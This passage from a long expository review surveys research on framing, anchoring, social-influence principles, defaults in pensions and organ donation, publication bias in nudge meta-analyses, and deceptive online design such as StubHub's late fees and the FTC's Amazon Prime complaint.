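The formula for losses is the same, except that a separate constant, δ, replaces γ. At the values Tversky and Kahneman estimated, people give small probabilities too much weight and moderate or large ones too little. An option with a single non-zero outcome scores w(p) × v(x), and an outcome that is certain has a weight of 1.

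The estimates came from 25 graduate students, who each spent three hours choosing between gambles and sure sums of money. The median values were 0.88 for both α and β, 2.25 for λ, 0.61 for γ and 0.69 for δ. Nobody has shown that people value lives exactly as these students valued dollars, so the calculation below is only an illustration.

| Wording | Option | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
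| Lives saved | 200 saved for certain | 200^0.88 | 105.9 |
| Lives saved | One-third chance that 600 are saved | 0.336 × 600^0.88 | 93.6 |
| Deaths | 400 die for certain | −2.25 × 400^0.88 | −438.5 |
| Deaths | Two-thirds chance that 600 die | 0.564 × (−2.25 × 600^0.88) | −353.1 |

Under prospect theory, the sure option has a higher value than the gamble (106 versus 94) when the outcomes are described as lives saved. When the same outcomes are described as deaths, the gamble has the higher value (−353 versus −439), so the preference reverses.

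The reversal comes from the curve of the value function. Saving 600 lives is worth only about 2.6 times as much as saving 200, so a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth less than saving 200 for certain. Likewise, 600 deaths are less than one and a half times as bad as 400, so a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths is less bad than 400 deaths for certain. The weighting function widens the gap between the two options worded as deaths by giving the two-thirds chance a weight of only 0.56. Loss aversion does not cause the reversal, because its factor of 2.25 multiplies both of these options and so cannot change their order. Without it, the certain option would score −195 and the gamble −157.

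Loss aversion matters more when a choice mixes gains with losses. In the 1992 experiment, the typical student would risk losing $100 on a coin toss only if the possible win was at least about $202. A later meta-analysis of more than 600 estimates, cited in Kühberger's (2023) *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, put the average λ at 1.955. When American legislators debated letting shops charge more for paying by credit card, the card industry asked for the difference to be called a cash discount rather than a card surcharge. The prices would be the same, but shoppers would experience a surcharge as a loss and a missed discount only as a forgone gain. Some economists also use loss aversion to explain why people stay with defaults.

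The formula predicts the same choice for everyone with the same parameters, but more than a fifth of the students in each group chose differently from its prediction. Kühberger criticizes prospect theory for not explaining such errors, and cites a 2023 comparison of four formal models in which a hybrid fitted most people's choices better than any single model.

### Does the wording carry information?

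The strongest challenge to the usual interpretation of the disease problem is that ordinary readers may not take the two versions to mean the same thing. "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400, whereas the description of the gamble covers both outcomes. The psychologist David Mandel has argued that many people take the sentence to mean that at least 200 will be saved. If they do, the sure programme is better when its result is worded as lives saved, and someone who chooses differently between the two versions has made no mistake. Kühberger reports that adding the missing half ("200 saved and 400 not saved") made the framing effect disappear in several experiments.

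Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie make a related argument, that a speaker's choice of frame can convey information. People tend to call a glass half full when they expected it to be emptier. A health official who talks about the 200 survivors may therefore be hinting that 200 is a good result, or even recommending the programme. A listener who takes the hint is relying on the official's judgement, which is often reasonable to do.

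DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, tested the argument about missing information. They wrote 18 descriptions of the options, some complete and some not, and combined them into 81 versions of the problem for one online sample and one student sample. Incomplete and mismatched descriptions explained a good deal of the variation in people's choices, a result prospect theory does not predict. But a considerable framing effect remained when they balanced the descriptions across the two wordings. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete*, repeated the experiment with 1,697 Americans. Of these, 477 chose between fully described options, and wording still affected their choices.

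Missing information therefore explains only part of the framing effect. The argument about hints is harder to dismiss, because even a complete description has to use some words and not others. Kühberger points out that the two wordings would be fully equivalent only if the speaker chose between them at random and the listener knew it, which rarely happens in conversation. If hints do explain the rest, the listener is reasoning soundly, and an official who says "saved" purely to win agreement is misusing the listener's trust.

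Framing may also work through the order in which reasons come to mind. Query theory proposes that a frame leads people to look first for reasons favouring one option, and that this makes reasons for the other harder to think of. *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (2025) found that changing the order in which people considered reasons reduced the effect of the frame from d = 0.92 to 0.39. A patient who hears only a survival rate might therefore reduce the frame's effect by listing the arguments against the operation first.

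These experiments don't settle which choices are mistakes. *When Are Decisions Improvable* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of identifying them: looking for specific misconceptions, asking people how confident they were, and checking whether the same pattern of choice appeared in a related task with a right answer. Which risky choices counted as mistakes depended on the method. Asking what a person would decide on reflection is still a sensible test of whether an influence exploited a bias, but these results suggest the answer will often depend on how the researcher asks.

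### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to move toward a number they saw earlier. In an experiment reported in 1974, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, in front of volunteers and then asked them what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median answer was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

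Researchers often express such results as an anchoring index, which divides the difference between the estimates by the difference between the anchors:

(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55 = 0.36, or 36%

An index of 0% means that people ignored the anchor, and an index of 100% means that their estimates moved as far as the anchor did. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people start from the anchor and adjust too little. Other psychologists later proposed that an anchor also brings to mind facts that fit it. For instance, a high asking price may draw a buyer's attention to the new kitchen and away from the damp.

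A wheel of fortune gives no information about the United Nations, so the volunteers had no good reason to let it influence their estimates. Telephone numbers were just as irrelevant in an experiment by Edward Russo and Paul Schoemaker. People worked out a date from their own telephone number before guessing when Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe, and their guesses followed the telephone numbers.

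In commerce, however, anchors usually carry some information. In the best-known example, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale (1987) took students and estate agents round a house and asked them to value it, giving them information packs in which the listing price varied. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, recounts that the agents averaged seven to nine years' experience and followed the listing price as closely as the students did. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman put the anchoring index at 41% for the agents and 48% for the students. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the agents largely denied it and credited the features of the house and their own professional judgement.

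Part of this influence could have been reasonable, since sellers normally take advice about the local market before setting a listing price, and the agents had no reason to suspect that an experimenter had made theirs up. But the agents said they hadn't relied on the price, rather than defending it as useful evidence, which suggests that it influenced them in a way they would not have endorsed. They may also have known that they relied on it and thought it unprofessional to admit. Requarth describes a clearer case, in which German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before deciding on a sentence and gave longer sentences after higher rolls.

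A later experiment, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, found an anchoring index of 67% for estate agents. At that rate, adding $30,000 to the listing price would raise the average valuation by about $20,000. Actual sales suggest a much weaker effect. In records of more than 14,000 transactions, pricing the average home 10% to 20% too high added only $117 to $163 to its sale price. Agents valuing a house for an experiment have no money at stake, whereas buyers have to pay for the house and can compare it with others nearby.

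### Reciprocity, commitment and other social pressures

The psychologist Robert Cialdini became famous for describing social pressure. His book *Influence* (1984) combined published experiments with what he had seen while training alongside salespeople and fundraisers. He originally listed six principles. He argued that people feel obliged to return favours (reciprocity) and to act in line with what they have already said or done (commitment). They also copy others (social proof), want what is running out (scarcity), defer to experts (authority) and agree more readily to requests from people they like (liking).

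Dennis Regan tested reciprocity in 1971. A student working for Regan posed as a fellow participant, left the room during a break, and sometimes came back with a Coca-Cola for the real participant. Later he asked the participant to buy raffle tickets. People who had received the drink bought roughly twice as many as those who hadn't.

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser (1966) ran the classic test of commitment, asking Californian householders to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawns. Of those who had received no earlier request, 17% agreed, compared with 76% of those who had already agreed to display a small sign about safe driving. Making a small request before a larger one is now called the foot-in-the-door technique. In later experiments its effect was much smaller on average, and in many there was no effect.

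*Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014), a large replication study, tested a related effect by repeating a 1950 experiment about letting reporters from a hostile country work in one's own. Participants were more willing to do so if they had first answered a question about whether that country should admit their reporters. The effect was modest (d = 0.30). It also concerns fairness between countries, which most people would defend as a reason to admit the reporters, rather than a favour done to get something in return.

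Klein and colleagues also showed participants a quotation saying that "a little rebellion, now and then, is a good thing". People agreed with it more when they thought it came from George Washington than when they thought it came from Osama bin Laden (d = 0.32). The original version of the experiment used Thomas Jefferson and Lenin, and in the 1940s the psychologist Solomon Asch objected to it, arguing that a new author changes what the sentence means. Washington and bin Laden would have had very different rebellions in mind, so a careful reader should respond to the name, and the result need not show blind deference.

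The same difficulty affects most of Cialdini's list. A full restaurant, for instance, is some evidence of good food. Cialdini regarded these responses as sensible shortcuts and reserved his anger for people who fake the evidence that triggers them, for example by inventing a queue or dressing an actor as a doctor. Customers deceived in this way may be reasoning well from false information.

### Which findings survived repetition

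Klein and colleagues ran their experiments as part of the first Many Labs project, which tested 13 effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples, most of them in the United States. The table gives the results most directly relevant to influence as standardised effect sizes (d).

| Effect | Original | Many Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring (four questions) | 0.93 | 1.17 to 2.42 |
| "Forbid" compared with "not allow" | 0.65 | 1.96 |
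| Disease problem | 1.13 | 0.60 |
| Fairness between countries | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Imagining contact with another group | 0.86 | 0.13 |
| Seeing a national flag | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Seeing money | 0.80 | −0.02 |

The original experiment had a different design, so its 0.93 isn't directly comparable with the replication's figures. The replication gave people true statements as anchors, such as that San Francisco is more than 1,500 miles from New York, or less than 6,000. Someone who doesn't know the distance can reasonably use either statement to estimate it. These very large effects therefore reflect information as well as bias, unlike the effect of the wheel of fortune, whose numbers had no bearing on the answer.

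The disease problem replicated at about half its original size. Kühberger reports that, across more than 40 similar experiments, 63% of people chose the sure option when it was a gain and 41% when it was a loss. This 22-point gap is still large, though well short of the 50 points in 1981. The effect does not seem to come from publication bias, since a meta-analysis that corrected for this put the overall effect of framing at d = 0.52. Living through a real epidemic didn't weaken the effect either, which *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* put at 0.69. Pilli and Nallur (2026) report in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* that the effect also appears when a chatbot poses the choice.

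The findings behind prospect theory have also largely been replicated. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020) gave 17 of the original 1979 choices to 4,098 people in 19 countries. Twelve of the 13 contrasts that had supported the theory replicated, though 77% of the individual effects were smaller than in 1979. Most of these choices compare different gambles, so the results support the theory's account of risk more than its account of how wording affects choices.

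Other problems from the 1981 paper have replicated less well. In one, 68% of students would drive 20 minutes to save $5 on a $15 calculator, but only 29% would do so for a $125 calculator. In another, 88% would still buy a $10 theatre ticket after losing a $10 bill, but only 46% would replace a lost ticket. *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, a 2025 replication, measured both effects on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1. The ticket effect fell from 0.44 to 0.17, and the calculator effect fell from 0.38 to 0.07. The calculator result counted as a failed replication, although the second Many Labs project had earlier found a weaker version of the effect.

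The clearest failures were in social priming, the idea that a passing cue can change people's attitudes or behaviour without their realising it. In one of the original experiments, Americans guessed what time of day photographs had been taken, and those whose photographs included an American flag then gave more conservative political answers. In another, a faint picture of $100 bills behind a questionnaire made people more approving of the existing social system. Klein and colleagues found no sign of either effect. The second project, *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), repeated a study in which reading about order in nature had made people keener to pursue their goals. The effect fell from d = 0.49 to −0.02, according to figures collected in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*. Like Vicary's popcorn messages, these cues had nothing to do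 with the decision and people barely noticed them, whereas framing and anchoring use words and numbers that people read and think about.

Even framing is much weaker in the form persuaders most often need. Few advertisers can offer customers a choice between a sure thing and a gamble. They are more likely to stress what people gain by doing something or lose by not doing it, as in a leaflet about cancer screening. Kühberger calls this goal framing and reports average effects on persuasion of only about d = 0.10. A review of 24 randomised trials on cancer found that warnings about losses slightly increased screening in the short run but did not change attitudes or intentions.

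In a meta-analysis of food studies, describing a product by its good side rather than its bad side improved attitudes by d = 0.82 but intentions by only 0.05. Shoppers may think more highly of beef labelled "80% lean" than of the same beef labelled "20% fat", but Kühberger notes that this kind of effect shrinks or disappears once people have tried the product.

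## Field trials of defaults and nudges

A default determines what happens if a person makes no choice, unlike framing, which changes how the choice is described. People pick an option more often when it is the default, a pattern called the default effect. Employers have used it to enrol staff in pensions, and governments have used it to register organ donors. Some online shops use it against their customers by pre-ticking the box for an extra.

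### Why people keep the default

The most obvious reason people keep a default is that switching takes effort. They may have to find a form and work out what to put on it, and people who intend to do this keep putting it off. People may also take the default as a recommendation from whoever set it. Or it may become their reference point, so they notice what they would lose by switching more than what they would gain.

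As with the pharmacist's default, only some of these explanations involve a bias. Someone who puts off a five-minute form for three years and regrets it shows a bias, as does someone who values an option more merely because it came first.

Researchers separate the possible causes of a default's effect by removing one at a time. If both options take a single click, effort can't explain much of the effect. If people learn that a computer chose the default at random, they have no reason to take it as advice. The reference point is harder to remove, so psychologists usually ask people to list their thoughts as they decide.

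Craig McKenzie, Michael Liersch and Stacey Finkelstein (2006) tested the idea that a default implies advice. They found that people who were willing to donate their own organs were more likely to favour making donation the default, and that other people inferred this willingness from the policy. People who take a default as advice can therefore be right about what the person who chose it thinks.

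Isaac Dinner and colleagues (2011) found evidence that defaults serve as reference points. They asked people to imagine that a builder had already fitted either an incandescent light bulb or an efficient one, and would swap it for the other free of charge. About 44% chose the incandescent bulb when it was already in place, compared with about 20% when the efficient bulb was. People tended to think first of reasons for keeping what they had, which accounted for much of the difference.

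Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) combined 58 default experiments and found an average effect of d = 0.68. Defaults worked better when people saw them as a recommendation or as something they already had, but the ease of switching made no reliable difference. A later review, *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, classes defaults as working by changing how much effort a choice takes, and estimates their effect at d = 0.58 (confidence interval 0.17 to 1.00). The disagreement over effort is partly due to differences in what people were deciding, since a click in an online experiment takes almost no effort while a pension form can take an evening.

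### Pension enrolment

In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied enrollment in a large American company's 401(k), a retirement account that employees pay into from their wages. Until April 1998, employees had to sign up. The company then began enrolling new staff automatically, putting 3% of their pay into a low-risk money market fund unless they opted out or chose something else. By mid-1999, 86% of employees hired under the new rule were taking part, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before it, even though the earlier group had worked there longer.

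The same default held some people's savings down. The company added 50 cents to every dollar employees contributed, up to 6% of their pay, so anyone who stayed at 3% received less than the full match. About 60% of the automatically enrolled participants kept both the 3% rate and the money market fund, a combination that hardly any earlier recruits had chosen. Some of them would probably have saved more if they had needed to fill in the form.

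Madrian and Shea also looked for signs that employees took the default as advice. The new default did not apply to people hired before April 1998, who still had to sign up and pick a fund. Yet those who signed up after the change put more of their money into the default fund than those who had signed up before it. Inertia could not explain the difference, because these employees had to choose the fund themselves. They had probably taken the company's choice as a recommendation, although the fund's cautious investments made it a poor one for a young worker.

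People hired in different years may differ in other ways, so a randomised trial gives firmer evidence. Joshua Blumenstock, Michael Callen and Tarek Ghani (2018) ran one with 949 employees of an Afghan mobile phone company. Some employees saved 5% of their salary unless they opted out, while others saved nothing unless they opted in. The default raised participation by about 40 percentage points, roughly as much as having the employer add 50% to whatever people saved. Further tests suggested that people put off the decision and found it tiring to work out how much to save. Putting off the decision is a bias, but the difficulty of working out how much to save is partly real, and a default spares people that effort.

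Employees don't accept every default. In *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate*, Beshears, Guo and colleagues studied a savings plan that took 12% of pay by default, far more than most. Only 25% of employees were still at that rate a year after joining, compared with about half in plans with lower defaults. Those who stayed at 12% tended to have lower incomes, which is worrying because they could least afford to have that much of their pay locked away.

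*Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, reports that nudges work about equally well whether people decide quickly or carefully, and whether or not they are told about the nudge. The effect depends on whether they already wanted the option. This suggests that nudges mostly move people who have no strong objection to where they end up. It doesn't rule out a bias, because a default that still works after people are told about it might be exploiting inertia.

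### Organ donation

The most famous claim about defaults is that they can save lives by increasing organ donation. It rests on a short paper by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein (2003), *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, which contains three pieces of evidence.

An online experiment asked 161 people whether they would be organ donors. Some imagined moving to a state where residents were not donors unless they signed up, and 42% agreed to donate. Others imagined a state where everyone was a donor unless they objected, and 82% stayed on as donors. A third group had to choose with no default, and 79% said yes. Since people could change the answer with a click, effort can explain little of the 40-point difference. The third group's answers also suggest that the opt-in default discouraged willing donors, rather than the opt-out default trapping unwilling ones. But the choice was hypothetical, and nobody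 had to discuss it with their family.

Johnson and Goldstein then compared European countries. In the four with opt-in systems, between 4% and 28% of people had consented. In the seven with opt-out systems the figure was at least 86%, and in Austria it was above 99%. The Netherlands had the highest rate of the opt-in countries, after a campaign that included a letter to more than 12 million people.

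The Dutch percentage is the share of people who had registered their consent, while the Austrian percentage is the share who had not opted out, including people who had never heard of the rule. The countries also differed in many ways besides their defaults. The comparison shows that few people object when silence counts as agreement, but it can't show how many of those who stayed silent would have agreed if asked.

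The third piece of evidence, on actual donors, showed a far smaller difference. After adjusting for factors such as religion and the quality of transplant services, Johnson and Goldstein estimated that an opt-out default raised the number of donors by about 16%, from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people. Consent is only one requirement for a transplant. The donor usually has to die in intensive care, staff have to recognise the opportunity, and surgeons have to be ready. In most opt-out countries doctors also ask the family, who can refuse. Spain has had an opt-out law since 1979, but transplant specialists usually credit its very high donation rate to the trained coordinators in its hospitals.

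Later studies cast doubt on even the 16% figure. Adam Arshad and colleagues (2019) compared 35 countries and found 20.3 deceased donors per million people under opt-out and 15.4 under opt-in, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Opt-out countries had far fewer living donors, who mostly give a kidney. Mattea Dallacker and colleagues (2024) followed five countries that had switched to opt-out and found no resulting increase in deceased donors. The default clearly changes who is on the register, but whether it changes the number of transplants depends on hospitals and families, who make their own decisions whatever the register contains.

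### What automatic enrolment adds to savings

Signing up for a pension is likewise useful only if people end up with more money in retirement, and researchers have now followed enough workers to check whether they do.

Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, examined nine American firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. They compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. A simple projection from the first year of employment, using the high acceptance rates in earlier research, suggested that these policies would raise saving by an average of 2.6% of income, or $1,300 a year for someone earning $50,000. When the economists included what happened later, the estimate fell to 0.6%, or $300 a year.

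At one of the nine firms, automatic enrolment raised the share of employees contributing by 72 percentage points. But the default rate was 2% of pay, so average contributions, including the employer's share, rose by only 1.6% of income. About a fifth of new recruits had left before the default could affect them.

At the four firms that introduced automatic enrolment alone, the first-year projection was 2.0% of income. Over five years, employees who had to opt in gradually caught up with those enrolled automatically, and some workers left before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions. These two factors lowered the estimate to about 1.5%. Withdrawals lowered it further, to 0.7%, and adjusting for differences in pay, age and other characteristics brought it to 0.6%.

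Older data also show workers catching up without automatic enrolment. NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* tracks workers hired before their company introduced it. About 55% were participating after two months and about 80% after 20. So for many people, a default brings forward something they would have done anyway.

Automatic increases had an even smaller effect, adding only 0.2% of income at the two firms that introduced them on top of automatic enrolment. An influential earlier study had suggested that about 85% of employees would accept them, but in a wider group of 21 plans, Choi and colleagues found that 43% accepted the first increase and 29% the third. Many of those who accepted would have raised their contributions at a similar pace without the policy. People still at the automatic enrolment firms after five years were much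 less passive than in the usual account of defaults. About half had actively changed their contribution rate at least twice.

Workers who left a job withdrew an average of 42% of their balance in cash. Some did not choose to, because the law let employers close accounts holding less than $1,000 and send the former employee a cheque. Automatic enrolment creates many small accounts, so this rule undid part of the nudge's effect by limiting workers' options. Choi and colleagues suggest that making savings harder to withdraw might achieve more than a better default.

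Nine firms are a small sample, and the estimates assume that people who change jobs join firms with similar plans and behave the same way. When the economists substituted the higher acceptance rates reported by Vanguard, a large pension manager, the combined policies still added only 1.1% of income. Even 0.6% is about a fifth of what comparable employees at the four enrolment firms were saving without the default. But the 0.6% figure may overstate the increase in wealth, because in research cited by Choi and colleagues, extra unsecured debt offset about 20% of the pension savings from automatic enrolment.

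People can cancel out a nudge's effect by changing their other behavior. One trial hid the option of paying only the monthly minimum from credit card customers who were setting up automatic payments. This did not reduce their debts, because they adjusted their other payments.

### How selective publication inflates an average

Defaults are one kind of nudge. The dispute about whether nudges work in general is mostly about publication bias, which can be a large problem.

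Suppose a reminder letter raises sign-ups for a benefit from 20% to 23%, a true effect of 3 percentage points. Ten teams each test it by sending the letter to 400 people and comparing them with 400 who receive nothing. With groups this small, chance alone will move the results several points up or down, and a team needs a difference of nearly 6 points to reach statistical significance, the usual standard for ruling out chance.

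| What reaches the journals | Results (pp) | Average (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| All ten trials | −2, 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 | 3.0 |
| Only the significant results | 7, 8 | 7.5 |
| The significant results, plus one that a team has adjusted | 6, 7, 8 | 7.0 |

Even if every team worked honestly, anyone who averages the published trials in the second row will think the letter is two and a half times as effective as it is. Small samples make this exaggeration much worse. With 10,000 people in each group, a difference of just over 1 point would be significant, so nearly all the trials would find a significant effect, and their average would be close to 3 points.

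The last row adds p-hacking, which means reworking an analysis until the result becomes significant. The team that found 5 points leaves out some awkward cases and gets 6. This makes its result less accurate but lowers the published average, because a modest effect is now published alongside two large ones. *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (2026) estimates that something like this has happened in nudge research. In its model, the average published effect is d = 0.53 and would have been 0.96 without p-hacking, though both averages are too high.

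Statisticians can try to correct for unpublished trials without seeing them. One method estimates how much more likely statistically significant results are to be published than others, then gives more weight to the kinds of results that are published less often. Another method compares small trials with large ones, because small trials will report bigger effects if only their lucky results are published. But small trials may also have bigger effects because of real differences between the trials, such as staff who deliver the nudge with more care, and then the correction will go too far.

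### The dispute over the average nudge

Stephanie Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined results from more than 200 papers and reported that nudges had an average effect of d = 0.43. They found signs of publication bias but judged the bias moderate. Two other teams soon corrected the same data for publication bias and got averages close to zero.

Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, combined several methods of correcting for publication bias, giving the most weight to those that best predicted the data. They also repeated the analysis using only the most precise result from each study. The table shows their estimates of d.

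| Type of nudge | Uncorrected | Corrected | Corrected, most precise results only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Changes to the structure of a choice, including defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Information, such as labels | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

For nudges as a whole, "no evidence" means that the data fitted an average effect and no average effect about equally well. For information nudges, the data favoured no average effect by about 34 to 1. For structural nudges, the analysis of the most precise results favoured an effect by about 3 to 1, although its size could have been anywhere from zero to nearly 0.5. Maier and colleagues also found that results varied widely within every type, so some nudges may work well even where the average is zero.

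The second team's paper, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022), emphasised this variation and argued that researchers should find out when nudges work. The team's corrected average was d = −0.01, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026). The same post objects to producing a single number at all, because it doesn't show the effect of any particular nudge. For example, an average of pension defaults and calorie labels is a poor guide to either. The blog Data Colada had made a similar criticism of the original average of 0.43.

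Defenders of defaults can therefore reply that the evidence for defaults is stronger than the evidence for other nudges. The corrected figures tend to support this, as do the pension trials, whose effects on enrolment are too large and consistent to be explained by selective publication. But the meta-analyses are weaker support than they appear, because their structural category also includes changes like moving food within reach, and none of the corrected estimates in the table is for defaults alone.

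Newer and larger reviews have narrowed the disagreement a little. Hu and colleagues (2025) combined 14 earlier meta-analyses, covering 1,638 studies and about 30 million people. *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports that their average effect was d = 0.27. One method of correcting for publication bias barely changed this estimate, but another reduced it to 0.004. Structural nudges again had a larger average effect than information (0.40 compared with 0.23), but the difference was not statistically reliable.

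In *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025) drew on 269 meta-analyses of nudges, financial incentives and "boosts", which teach people to make better decisions. The average effect was 0.173 before correction and 0.063 after, with strong evidence that it was above zero. They estimated that the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.129 around that average. If those effects follow a bell curve, about one in seven is larger than 0.2, and nearly a third are below zero. An official who picks an intervention from this literature without testing it could easily pick one that does nothing or backfires.

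### Trials by government nudge units

Correction methods rely on guesses about the missing trials, so it is better to find a set with none missing. Several governments have set up "nudge units", teams that test small changes to public services. Two of the largest in the United States gave researchers their complete records.

In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared these records, which covered 126 randomised trials and 23 million people, with nudge trials in academic journals. The trials measured take-up, the share of people who did what the nudge encouraged, such as applying for a benefit. The average nudge raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points, or about a third, in the journal trials and by 1.4 points, or 8%, in the nudge units' trials. Because DellaVigna and Linos had the full record, they assumed that the units had not reported selectively, and *Exploring open science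 practices in behavioural public policy research* describes the statistical checks they ran on that assumption.

A typical journal trial gave the nudge to about 500 people, compared with about 10,000 in a typical nudge unit trial. Selective publication inflates the average effect more when trials are small, as in the invented example. *RCTs to Scale* uses a model to estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, accounts for about 70% of the gap, or about 5 of the 7.3 points. Most of the rest came from differences between the nudges themselves. For instance, academics more often tested them face to face, while the units relied heavily on letters and emails.

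The Data Colada post *Meaningless Means #2* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2022) criticises this comparison too. It argues that the 8.7-point average includes some studies that don't properly test a nudge and averages others whose results can't sensibly be combined. If this is right, the exact division of the gap means less than it appears to. The criticism does not apply to the 126 government trials, which still show a small average effect in real services.

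That small effect can be worth having. If a better letter to a million people raises take-up by 1.4 percentage points, 14,000 more of them sign up, at almost no extra cost. But the figure doesn't cover defaults, because DellaVigna and Linos excluded nudges that changed one. It also doesn't measure how well governments can exploit biases, because many of the letters reminded people of a deadline or explained a form more clearly. Someone who applies for a benefit after learning that it exists has responded to information.

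## Evidence from online commerce and advertising: deceptive design and targeted messages

A government nudge unit can often influence people only through a letter or an email. An online shop designs every page a customer sees between choosing a product and paying for it, so it decides when the full price appears, which button is largest and how many clicks it takes to leave. Advertisers and political campaigns usually control only a message, but they can now choose precisely who receives it.

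### How deceptive designs work

A deceptive design, or dark pattern, is an interface built to lead users into choices they would not otherwise make. According to *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021), such designs typically exploit cognitive biases. But many also hide a fact or make it harder to refuse, which could change even a careful customer's choice.

| Design | Example | Bias it may exploit | Cost or false belief it creates |
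|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden fees | A booking charge appears on the last page | Anchoring on the first price | The item looks cheaper than it is, and comparing totals takes longer |
| Obstructed cancellation | Several pages of offers come before the real "cancel" button | Putting off small chores | Leaving takes time, and some people think they have already left |
| False urgency | A countdown restarts when the page reloads | Wanting what is running out | The customer thinks the offer is about to end |
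| Repeated prompts | An app keeps asking for access and offers "Not now" but never "No" | Giving in for immediate relief | Refusing costs a little time on every visit |

Arunesh Mathur and colleagues (2019) used software to search about 11,000 shopping sites and found 1,818 instances of deceptive design on roughly 11% of them. The software read only text, so it will have missed designs that rely on colour or layout.

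### Mild and aggressive designs

Luguri and Strahilevitz told about 2,000 American adults that they were being signed up for a data protection plan, free for six months and then billed monthly. The University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* reports that participants believed their own money was at stake, although nobody paid anything and the researchers told them the truth afterwards.

One group saw a plain choice between accepting and declining, and 11% accepted. A second group saw a mild design, in which the button for accepting was already selected and marked as recommended, while the alternative was labeled only "Other options". Anyone who chose the alternative had to state that they did not want to protect their data and give a reason. In this group, 26% accepted. People in a third group who still refused had to view pages about identity theft, with a timer that stopped them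 from skipping ahead, and then answer a confusingly worded question about whether they were sure. This aggressive design raised acceptance to 42%.

The plan cost $2.99 a month for some participants and $8.99 for others, but the price had no significant effect on how many accepted. This suggests that people weren't weighing up what the plan was worth. Only the aggressive design annoyed people, so a company that cares about its reputation may do better with the mild one. Less educated participants were more susceptible to the mild design.

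A second experiment tested the tactics separately. Putting the price in small print, or asking a trick question, raised acceptance from about 15% to 30% or more. Making people do more work to refuse also raised it. Telling people that many others had signed up had a smaller effect, and a message that the offer would soon end had none. The most effective tactics kept people from understanding what they were agreeing to. The experiment covered only one product, though, and a deadline for buying data protection may be less believable than one for a hotel room.

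### Showing fees late: the StubHub experiment

*Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment by StubHub, a website where people resell tickets. StubHub charged buyers a fee of 15% plus any shipping, which it included in its listed prices until August 2015. It then showed a random half of its visitors prices without the fee until checkout. For a $100 seat, these visitors saw $100 while choosing and at least $115 at checkout. The experiment included several million people and lasted about ten days.

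Visitors who saw the fee late spent about 21% more. They were 14% more likely to buy at least one ticket, and the buyers among them spent about 5% more each, mainly because they chose better seats. These are relative increases, and outsiders can't convert the 14% into percentage points because StubHub kept its purchase rates confidential.

The site's click records show that about 28% of the late-fee group clicked on a ticket to see its details, compared with 24% of the group that saw the full price from the start. But at the final step, only 19% of the late-fee group completed the purchase, compared with 33% of the other group. Many people evidently hadn't expected the fee and left when they saw it. But everyone who bought a ticket had seen the total before paying, so a false belief about the price can't fully explain the extra sales.

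Effort is part of the explanation. To compare the full cost of two seats, visitors who didn't see the fee until checkout had to work it out themselves or take each seat to the checkout. They were twice as likely as the others to look at three or more listings, but fewer than a quarter of them went back to look again after seeing the fee. A buyer may sensibly pay the extra $15 to avoid a new search they expect to take ten minutes, but paying because the seats already feel like their own is a bias. The click records can't distinguish between these two reasons.

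Experience with the site reduced the effect only a little. People who had visited at least ten times still spent about 15% more when the fee appeared late. In September StubHub moved everyone to late fees, and Blake and colleagues followed the buyers from both groups for three months. Buyers who had already seen the late fee spent as much as those who were new to it. If surprise alone explained the effect, the buyers who had already seen the late fee should have become more careful.

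### Amazon Prime

Amazon Prime is a subscription that includes faster delivery and streaming video, and in June 2023 it cost $14.99 a month or $139 a year in the United States. That month, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued Amazon over how it signed people up for Prime and let them cancel. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief, and Other Equitable Relief* (2023) alleged that Amazon had knowingly enrolled millions of people without their consent.

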